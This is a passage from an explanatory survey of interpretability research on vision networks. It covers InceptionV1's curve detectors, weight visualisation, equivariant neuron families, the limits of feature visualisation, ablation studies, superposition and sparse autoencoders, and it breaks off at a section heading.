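### Photographs and hand-made labels

To see the full range of one of the ten neurons, number 379, the team sampled ImageNet images at many activation levels and recorded the neuron's value before ReLU. That value averages about −200, and the neuron is active in only 11% of cases.

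| Value before ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves in the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, tilted or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs, or curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

One researcher then sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His labels matched the activations well, with clear curves at the top of the range and opposing curves at the bottom.

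Weak activations are harder to interpret. Because strong activations are so rare, most images that the labeller would have classed as curves apparently activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributes this partly to labelling errors and did not calculate what share of all curves the neuron detects.

The team weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average activation. By this measure, an activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 positions counts as much as an activation of 10 that occurs 50 times. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that the researcher had missed, but this second check was not blind, because the team found those curves by looking at what had excited the neuron.

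Many of the images that activated the neuron most were clocks, so it might be a clock detector. Multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight gives its exact contribution to the value before ReLU. The largest contributions came from the curves in the images.

### Drawn curves

Photographs don't come with labels for the angle and radius of their curves, so the team drew thousands of curves with different angles and radii. Some of these simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and changes of colour made little difference. Tighter curves activated them over a wider range of orientations, as expected, since a tight arc contains more directions than a shallow one.

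A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the neurons responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. They also responded to angles, most strongly when the corner closely matched the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. So the neurons prefer curves, but their response falls off gradually as shapes become less like the preferred curve.

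The drawings also showed that the detector can be too sensitive, as changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved its activation by several standard deviations. Photographs would probably not have revealed this, because two photographs never differ in only one respect.

The team also rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As the photographs turned, that neuron's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve, while the activation of the neuron with the next orientation rose. Together the ten neurons cover nearly the full circle of orientations. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help to fill the gaps.

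### Reading the weights

The previous layer, mixed3a, contains cruder curve detectors. Unlike the ten neurons in mixed3b, they often also respond to a curve in the opposite orientation. According to Olah and colleagues, the 5×5 weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are arranged in a curve, with positive weights along the arc and small negative weights or zeros around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for a curve at each point where the curve should be. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

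A simplified version shows why this arrangement helps. Suppose a neuron should detect arches and has these weights from an early arch detector:

```
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
```

Its weights from an early detector of bowls (upside-down arches) are the negatives of these, and its bias is −2. A straight line resembles both shapes a little, so we assume each early detector outputs 0.5 along a line and 1 along its own shape.

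| Shape | From arch detector | From bowl detector | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch along the positive weights | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Horizontal line through the top row | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bowl touching the three middle cells of the top row | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The early detectors respond to the line, but their contributions cancel. With the real weights, the contributions cancel less exactly, which fits the weak response to straight edges.

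Early detectors oriented slightly differently from the later neuron have larger weights towards one end of the arc. This makes sense because a curve changes direction along its length, so a tilted detector fits one end better than the other.

The inputs of the early curve detectors follow the same principle. Gabor filters feed neurons that respond to short stretches of line, these feed detectors of lines and small curves, and those feed the curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next neuron detects. Many small weights also connect to other neurons, and Olah and colleagues do not know what most of them do.

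The ten neurons also connect strongly to neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This is what one would expect if the network uses them as curve detectors, but weights alone don't establish how much the final output depends on them. The team has more direct evidence of such dependence for a different neuron. Olah (2020), in the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reports that removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks caused InceptionV1 to misclassify animals facing right.

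### Building the detector by hand

If the account of the weights is correct, it should be possible to build a curve detector from that account alone. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. One of them chose the weights of a new network without looking at those of InceptionV1, and used a small Python program to fill them in. The new network has hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 weights, and follows the same sequence from Gabor filters to lines, early curves and curves.

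The team showed drawn curves to both networks, again varying the radius and orientation. The handmade neurons roughly matched the originals. However, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, notes in the Alignment Newsletter that they did not handle different colours and textures, unlike the originals.

This test is demanding because a vague or mistaken description would not have produced a working network. It shows that the described method is enough to detect drawn curves. InceptionV1 may still do something extra, and the trouble with colour and texture suggests that it does. Some of the unexplained small weights may be responsible.

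### Displaying weights that don't connect to pixels

A kernel between two deeper layers is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. *Visualizing Weights* describes methods for dealing with this problem.

The simplest method is to draw a kernel next to the feature visualisations of the two neurons it connects. The pictures make the kernel easier to interpret, much as meaningful variable names make a program easier to read. A grid of these drawings can show the connections between two whole groups of neurons. Another method is to take all the weights at one position of the kernel and generate an image that excites that combination of channels. For a neuron that responds to cars, this produced windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones.

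These drawings are only as accurate as the names given to the neurons. If a feature visualisation misrepresents a neuron, every kernel shown next to it is misleading too.

#### Reducing many channels to a few

A neuron may have hundreds of input channels, many with similar kernels. Non-negative matrix factorisation groups them by approximating the weights as

W(p, c) ≈ Σ S(p, f) · C(f, c)

where p is a position in the kernel, c is an input channel and the sum runs over a few factors f. C gives the amount of each channel in a factor and S gives the factor's spatial pattern. In the version the team used, C can't be negative but S can.

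Take a neuron with four input channels and kernels one row high:

| Input channel | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Fine texture 1 | [2, 0, -2] |
| Fine texture 2 | [1, 0, -1] |
| Smooth texture 1 | [-2, 0, 2] |
| Smooth texture 2 | [-1, 0, 1] |

Two factors reproduce these kernels exactly. One combines the fine textures in the ratio 2 to 1 and has the pattern [1, 0, -1]. The other combines the smooth textures in the same ratio and has the pattern [-1, 0, 1]. If C could be negative, a single factor would be enough, but it would mix fine and smooth textures with opposite signs. Not allowing negative values in C keeps the two groups in separate factors, which makes each factor easier to name.

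The factors have drawbacks. Some still combine unrelated channels, and a factor is not a neuron, so it has no ReLU of its own. If every neuron in a layer has different factors, it is also hard to combine the results into an account of the layer.

#### Multiplying weights through a layer

Many branches of InceptionV1 first squeeze their input into a small number of channels with 1×1 kernels and then apply 3×3 or 5×5 kernels. The squeezed channels tend to respond to several unrelated things. To skip them, researchers multiply the two sets of weights:

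V(k, c, u, v) = Σ B(k, m, u, v) · A(m, c)

Here A(m, c) is the weight from input channel c to squeezed channel m, B(k, m, u, v) is the weight from squeezed channel m to neuron k at offset (u, v), and the sum runs over m. The curve-shaped weights described above are products of this kind.

Multiplying weights across layers can also reveal a simpler pattern. One neuron in mixed3b responds to a black-and-white centre and gets its strongest input from neurons that compare black-and-white on one side with colour on the other. The multiplied weights from one layer further back show that colour at the centre inhibits the neuron.

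Multiplying the weights ignores the ReLU between layers, so real influences can cancel out, as they did for the boundary detector in InceptionV1. In such cases, researchers can calculate the gradient for a particular image, which reflects which neurons are active, or search for the largest gradient that any image produces.

### A detector nobody had predicted

Because curves are an obvious thing to look for, researchers may be too easily convinced that they have found curve detectors. It therefore helps to also study neurons that researchers found before they could explain them. While cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1, the team came across 15 neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) analyses them with the same methods as the curve detectors.

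Images that typically activate these neurons include the mesh of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird against a blurred background. The neurons also respond to the text of a watermark and to the brushed metal beside the screen of a music player, so they do not only detect object boundaries. In a controlled test, the researchers made images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the orientation and the ratio between the two patterns. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 neurons covered all 360 degrees.

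Factorising the weights gave two groups of input neurons, one for fine texture and one for smooth texture. The researchers checked this with uniform patterns of different wavelengths, and each group responded to the expected range regardless of the patterns' orientation. Every detector they analysed combined the same two groups, with positive weights for fine texture on one side and for smooth texture on the other. The detector's orientation depends only on where these weights are.

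The layer between the two groups and the detectors has few channels, which may have made the factors cleaner. But the researchers found similar factors in networks without such a layer.

The 15 neurons' connections to mixed3b help show how the network uses them. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries. These eight usually respond in the same way whichever side has the fine detail. Negative weights also matter, because a change of texture in the middle of a region suggests that the region isn't one continuous object.

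The researchers found individual neurons with similar responses in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all at 29% to 33% of the network's depth. However, they selected the closest matches from large numbers of neurons and did not report how close a match to expect by chance.

### Families of rotated copies

The curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors both form families whose members detect the same thing in different orientations. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe this with a concept from mathematics. A function f is equivariant if

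f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Suppose ten curve detectors are 36 degrees apart and an upright curve gives the activations 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.3. After the image turns by 36 degrees, they become 0.3, 1, 0.3 and seven zeros. Rotating the image has the same effect as moving each activation to the next neuron. In InceptionV1 this holds only approximately, and some families have gaps.

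The weights have a matching symmetry. If T rotates a neuron's preferred orientation, then

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

where the kernel itself also rotates. The orientation of a family can appear or disappear from one layer to the next:

| Inputs | Outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preferred orientation | Preferred orientation | Fine and smooth textures to high-low frequency detectors |
| Preferred orientation | No preferred orientation | Curves to circles |
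| Preferred orientation | Preferred orientation | Early curves to later curves |

Because of this symmetry, a researcher who understands one curve detector mostly understands the other nine, and the same applies to the neurons that feed them. Shah estimates that the symmetry reduces how much there is to explain in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

Rotation is most common in the early layers. Other families contain copies for different colours, and circle detectors exist in many sizes, with the larger ones in later layers. Mirror images become more common in the middle layers. For example, InceptionV1 has separate sequences of neurons, spanning three layers, for dog heads facing left and right. The two sequences inhibit each other, and a later neuron then combines them and responds to both directions.

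Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, to check that they were not imagining the patterns they saw. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, it learned families of neurons for curves, object boundaries, small bumps and the direction of fur, much like those in InceptionV1. The rotated copies are not evidence, because the design guaranteed them, but it did not require the network to learn curves or fur. However, the network classified images very badly because the researchers had not tried to tune it.

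#### From lines to dog heads

The team's catalogue of the early layers covers 1,056 neurons, and they have also studied many later ones. The following table gives examples.

| Layer | What some of the neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| conv2d1 | Edges, regardless of which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | Early curves, small circles, triangles, changes from fine to smooth texture |
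| mixed3b | Curves, spirals, object boundaries, fur that parts in a certain direction |
| mixed4a | Complex shapes and three-dimensional forms |
| mixed4b and mixed4c | Dog heads, cars |

Names for neurons become more debatable in deeper layers. One neuron in mixed4a looked like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team now regards it as a detector of tilted circles. Each name fits some of the images, and someone who had tested the neuron only with drawn curves would have kept the first one.

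### How feature visualisations can mislead

Much of this work depends on feature visualisations, both as evidence and as names for neurons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that they can be completely wrong. They modified InceptionV1 so that a neuron would respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a doughnut. The modified neuron computes

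A = ReLU( D − kE ) + ReLU( F − k(1 − E) )

where D responds to doughnuts, F responds to feathers and k is a very large number. E comes from a small added classifier, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualisation. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and A equals D, so the optimisation draws a doughnut.

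They applied this to the whole last layer and gave every neuron the picture of another. The share of photographs the network classified correctly fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different trick, they made all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without reducing the network's accuracy.

These results came from tampering with the network, so they show what is possible, not what is typical. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested the unmodified InceptionV1. They used neurons in the last layer because each of these should respond to one known class. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same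 class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a picture of a cat made by optimisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The earliest layers can be expected to respond somewhat differently to optimised images, which have strange colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that the middle layers should at least respond to the same parts of objects. They tested output neurons, so their results don't directly show whether the pictures of curves are reliable. A curve detector has far fewer layers below it where processing could diverge.

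#### What a maximum leaves open

There is also a mathematical limit. Feature visualisation looks for the image with the highest activation, and the highest and lowest points of a function reveal little about the values in between. Take two neurons that each see two pixels with values from 0 to 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

h(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Suppose two neurons take the same two pixels as input, and both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. Perfect visualisations of the two neurons would be identical, even if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1 when only the first pixel is white.

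Geirhos and colleagues proved similar results for neural networks and several other broad classes of function. Someone who knows only a function's highest and lowest points can't even be sure of telling whether its value for a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. These theorems concern the worst case, and a method can still work well in most real cases.

The researchers advise using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. The case for curve detectors largely meets this standard, because photographs, drawn curves, the weights and the handmade network all support it. Most neurons in the catalogue have been studied far less closely, so their names are less well supported.

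### Whether the images help people

A feature visualisation can be accurate and still mislead people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can use these images to predict what a neuron will do. Ten participants saw either feature visualisations or ordinary photographs that strongly or weakly activate a neuron in InceptionV1. They then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly.

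Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than others. With one example image instead of a full set, the scores fell to 65% and 73%.

Supporters of feature visualisation could reply that an optimised image is meant to contain only what excites the neuron. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so they can't show which of the two matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a square of 90×90 pixels covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the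 other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the neuron more.

| Example images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | About 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66% to 67% |

Feature visualisations had no clear advantage even in the task designed to suit them. People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. Seeing examples raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points. These experiments mostly used randomly chosen neurons, so their results apply more to the typical neuron than to the ten curve detectors.

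### One old network and chosen neurons

Nearly all the detailed cases come from one 2014 network, InceptionV1, and the researchers chose which neurons to present. They often picked the clearest examples, as they say in the article on rotated copies. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. Well-understood neurons are therefore not rare exceptions, at least in the early layers. But that leaves about 7,000 others, and the team itself decided what counted as understood.

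Borowski and colleagues independently compared neurons that looked easy to interpret with randomly chosen ones. Participants predicted the activations of the first group only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had few participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, a ResNet and networks trained on photographs of places. They call this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can produce similar pictures but do different things, and nobody had traced the weights in all these networks as carefully as in InceptionV1.

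Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 to ConvNeXt and vision transformers. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 neurons, with a task similar to Borowski and colleagues'. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better with any of the newer networks than with InceptionV1, and slightly worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. More training data didn't help either.

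So InceptionV1 is not a uniquely easy case, but the 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which people compare photographs from the two extremes of a neuron's range. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers used less extreme photographs. The study sampled neurons at random and excluded the first layers, so it doesn't show whether the newer networks have families of curve detectors.

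### Automating the search for circuits

It took months to explain ten neurons, so analysing a large network by hand is impractical. Andrade (2025) describes an automated procedure that starts from one of AlexNet's output neurons, such as the one for a particular breed of dog. The procedure scores each connection in the network by its estimated contribution to that neuron's activations. It then removes the lowest-scoring connections until the remaining circuit only just meets a chosen standard of accuracy. Finally, it tests the circuit on new images to check that it doesn't work only for the images used to find it.

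A related conference abstract, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, reports how well reduced circuits can replace the original ones for AlexNet's 1,000 output neurons. The median circuit needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score.

The procedure finds these circuits by testing what the output depends on, which is an advantage over following the largest weights. But 5% of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights is still about 3 million, and the procedure doesn't explain what the neurons in these circuits respond to. Someone would still have to test those neurons with photographs and drawings and examine their weights, as the OpenAI team did for curves. AlexNet is also two years older than InceptionV1, so this work makes the analysis faster but doesn't extend it to newer designs.

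## Whether single neurons are the right unit to study

Labelling, visualising and tracing neurons one at a time makes sense only if single neurons carry meaningful information. If the information lies mainly in combinations of neurons, an accurate picture of one neuron could still explain little. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers debated this by asking whether neurons that respond mostly to one class of image matter more than others.

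### Removing neurons one at a time

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They set one neuron's activation to zero at every position and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. They compared this increase with the neuron's class selectivity index, which contrasts its mean activation for one class with its mean for all the others.

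The rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Selective neurons were also no more important than unselective ones in the ImageNet network. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading, and that such neurons might even harm a network.

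Nearly all of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers. One would expect this if those layers contain edge detectors, which have low class selectivity but are useful for almost every class. Morcos and colleagues said they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so their results aren't evidence against edge detectors.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy hides the damage caused by removing neurons. Three of them, Bolei Zhou, David Bau and Antonio Torralba, had helped create Network Dissection the year before. The team removed neurons from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured accuracy for each class separately.

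One neuron in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. A loss of 50 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

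For more than half the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, almost any disturbance will lower accuracy on some class, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of neurons. Removing a mixture lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a single neuron did.

The two studies agree that removing the more selective neurons did less harm to overall accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues also found that it did more harm to the worst-affected class. Feucht and Bau describe a similar case, in which removing a single "snow" neuron from a VGG-16 trained on scenes lowered accuracy for ski resorts by 9% to 10%. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

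### Changing selectivity during training

Removing a neuron from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean class selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The table shows the effects of reducing selectivity in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet and in two networks trained on CIFAR-10.

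| Network | Selectivity divided by | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.6 | +2.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20 | 2.5 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20 | About 20 | About −2 |
| VGG-16 | 5 | −0.5 |
| VGG-16 | 10 | About −1 |

Rewarding selectivity lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25%.

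The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single neurons to weighted sums of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums with the highest class selectivity, and found that these had become less selective too.

These results are about selectivity for classes, and selectivity for edges may work differently. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that networks with more orientation-selective neurons tended to classify new images better. Removing the neurons most selective for orientation also did more harm than removing the least selective ones.

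A later test suggested that class-selective neurons matter mainly at the start of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 passes over ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell over the next few. Removing selective neurons did the most harm during this early phase, although removing random neurons did more harm throughout training. In the last group of layers, selective neurons stayed important.

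Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers. A penalty applied from the start of training reduced accuracy for as long as it stayed on, but one introduced after the first pass hardly affected accuracy. They think the class-selective neurons in a trained network's early and middle layers are left over from this phase, but do not know why the phase matters.

### What an ablation measures

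An ablation measures how much a finished network depends on one neuron while all the others remain in place. Suppose two neurons both output 1 when a bed is visible and 0 otherwise, and a neuron in the next layer computes

ReLU( a₁ + a₂ − 0.5 )

For a bed, its activation is 1.5. It falls to 0.5 if either bed neuron is removed and to 0 if both are. If the network answers "bedroom" whenever this activation is positive, removing one neuron doesn't change the answer, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

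Removing neurons in groups can reveal this redundancy. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever neuron's loss most reduced accuracy for a chosen class. On average, accuracy for that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

Another problem is that other neurons may compensate for an ablated one. Neurons in the same layer usually can't respond to the ablation, because their inputs haven't changed, but neurons in later layers can, for example when the ablated neuron had been inhibiting them. Training allows much more compensation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network while randomly switching off half the neurons in the fifth layer, each of those neurons became less important to any single class, and neurons in the fourth layer became more important.

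The result also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Consider one neuron that is usually silent and another that is always active:

| Usual activations | Replaced by zero | Replaced by the mean | Replaced by the value from a random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for nine images in ten, otherwise 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 or 5 |
| Between 4 and 6 | 0 | 5 | Between 4 and 6 |

Zero is a normal value for the first neuron but never occurs in the second, so setting the second to zero gives the next layer an input unlike any in training. Using the mean has the opposite problem. Resampling, which takes the value from another image, always gives a realistic activation for that neuron. But it can introduce false information, such as signs of a bed in a picture of a beach, and the activation may still be unrealistic in combination with those of the other neurons.

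Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with the mean damaged their CIFAR-10 networks more than replacing them with zero, so they used zero throughout. But in the digit classifier with the secret rule, zeroing a group of neurons made the network assign almost every image to one class. The right replacement value depends on what the neuron normally does, and a result is more convincing if it holds for several values.

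### Neurons with several meanings

Even a neuron that matters to the output may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualisation produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common feature, such as a shape shared by cat faces and car fronts.

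Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single kernel connecting them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

One explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated features is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars. The next layer has no equivalent neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues suggest that mixing frees neurons for other tasks.

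#### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but must represent cats, dogs and cars. A cat activates the first neuron, a dog activates the second, and a car activates both. The next layer can recover all three features:

- cat = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)
- dog = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)
- car = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

| Image | a₁ | a₂ | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
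| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, yet the code works for single objects. It fails when a cat and a dog appear together, because together they produce the same activations as a car. It also misses a faint car that activates both neurons at 0.4. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and it makes the code somewhat less precise.

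Larger layers can represent many more features per neuron. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features stored along these directions interfere with one another only slightly.

### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

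f(i) = ReLU( e(i) · x + c(i) )

x ≈ b + Σ f(i) d(i)

The weights e(i) and the bias c(i) determine when feature i is active, and d(i) is its direction, which shows how much of each neuron it contains. With every d(i) scaled to length 1, training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ Σ f(i)

This applies the idea of Olshausen and Field's sparse coding to activations instead of pixels. In the two-neuron example, two features pointing along the neurons would rebuild all the activations perfectly, with feature strengths adding up to 1 for a cat or a dog and 2 for a car. A third feature pointing halfway between the neurons can represent the car with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when cars have their own feature, which pushes the autoencoder to learn one.

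However, the penalty does not depend on what the features mean. If the layer had separate neurons for cats and dogs, and the two animals often appeared together, the same calculation would favour a feature for "cat and dog". An autoencoder can therefore learn common combinations as well as features that the network itself uses as units.

#### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b leave gaps between their preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing orientations by training sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had neurons. They learned from activations at ten positions in each ImageNet image, with strong activations over-represented.

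Gorton tested the mixed3b features with drawn curves, as the original team had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations for which no neuron existed. The network evidently had information about these orientations, but researchers could not find it by examining single neurons.

Other features separated the different patterns that a single neuron responds to. One neuron in layer conv2d1, which the original team could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A mixed3b neuron that responds most to object boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

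The least clear case was a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty λ, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger. This fits the view that the double feature was an error of the autoencoder, but it also means that the result depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

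Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey, and describes what the features respond to without testing how removing one changes the network's output. The mixed3b autoencoder also covered only the 5×5 branch, and a later one trained on the whole layer learned no feature confined to that branch. Even the most concentrated features, which included curve detectors, had only about 80% of their positive weight there. Work in 2025 extended the method to later layers, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* proposes automated analysis to cover the whole network.

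### One feature for all the curves

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that a single feature covers curves of different orientations. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original curve detectors, is a co-author. The team modified the sparse autoencoder so that each feature is a block of directions that switch on and off together. The block's overall strength shows that a curve is present, and the mix of directions shows its orientation.

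When Fel and colleagues applied this method to InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. They split the loop into waves by how many times each repeats per turn. The waves that repeat once, twice and three times accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

A neuron's tuning then depends on which waves it takes as input. The table gives the activations of two hypothetical neurons, where θ is the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation.

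| Neuron | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ) | 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(cos 2θ) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Unlike ordinary curve detectors, some families of InceptionV1 neurons respond equally to opposite curves. On Fel and colleagues' account, a neuron that responds to two orientations isn't necessarily storing two unrelated features.

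The loop alone is weak evidence against studying single neurons, because any family of overlapping curve detectors would produce one. When a curve rotates through a full turn, the activations of all ten detectors return to their starting values, so they trace a loop on a graph with one axis per detector. "Ten detectors" and "one feature with an orientation" can both be correct descriptions of these activations. The single feature is the more compact description, but it does not explain why the network has these ten neurons instead of ten other slices through the loop.

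Fel and colleagues also tested compactness in DINOv3, a newer vision network trained without labels. They counted the bits needed to describe its activations to a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest bits, and blocks allowed up to 16 directions used only about three on average. DINOv3 is a transformer, so these figures may differ for convolutional networks.

### Why ReLU can favour single neurons

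If only the overall geometry of a layer mattered, any rotated set of axes would be as useful to study as the neurons. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), this is true of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models. Mixing these numbers and undoing the mixing in the next weights leaves the model's output unchanged.

ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the weighted sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes along which ReLU acts, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis. This favours aligning features with neurons during training, but *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it does not guarantee alignment, and features often aren't aligned.

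To test whether the activation function causes activations to align with individual neurons, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) changes the function so that it acts along different axes. After training, activations clustered around the new axes rather than the neurons. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, since activations would otherwise have still clustered around the neurons.

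ReLU may also help to explain why some neurons are easier to interpret than others. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that neurons were harder to interpret if they tended to be active together with the rest of their layer. When a neuron is active alone, it has to represent the input by itself, whereas neurons that are active together can jointly represent an input in many different ways.

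### Comparing neurons with random rotations

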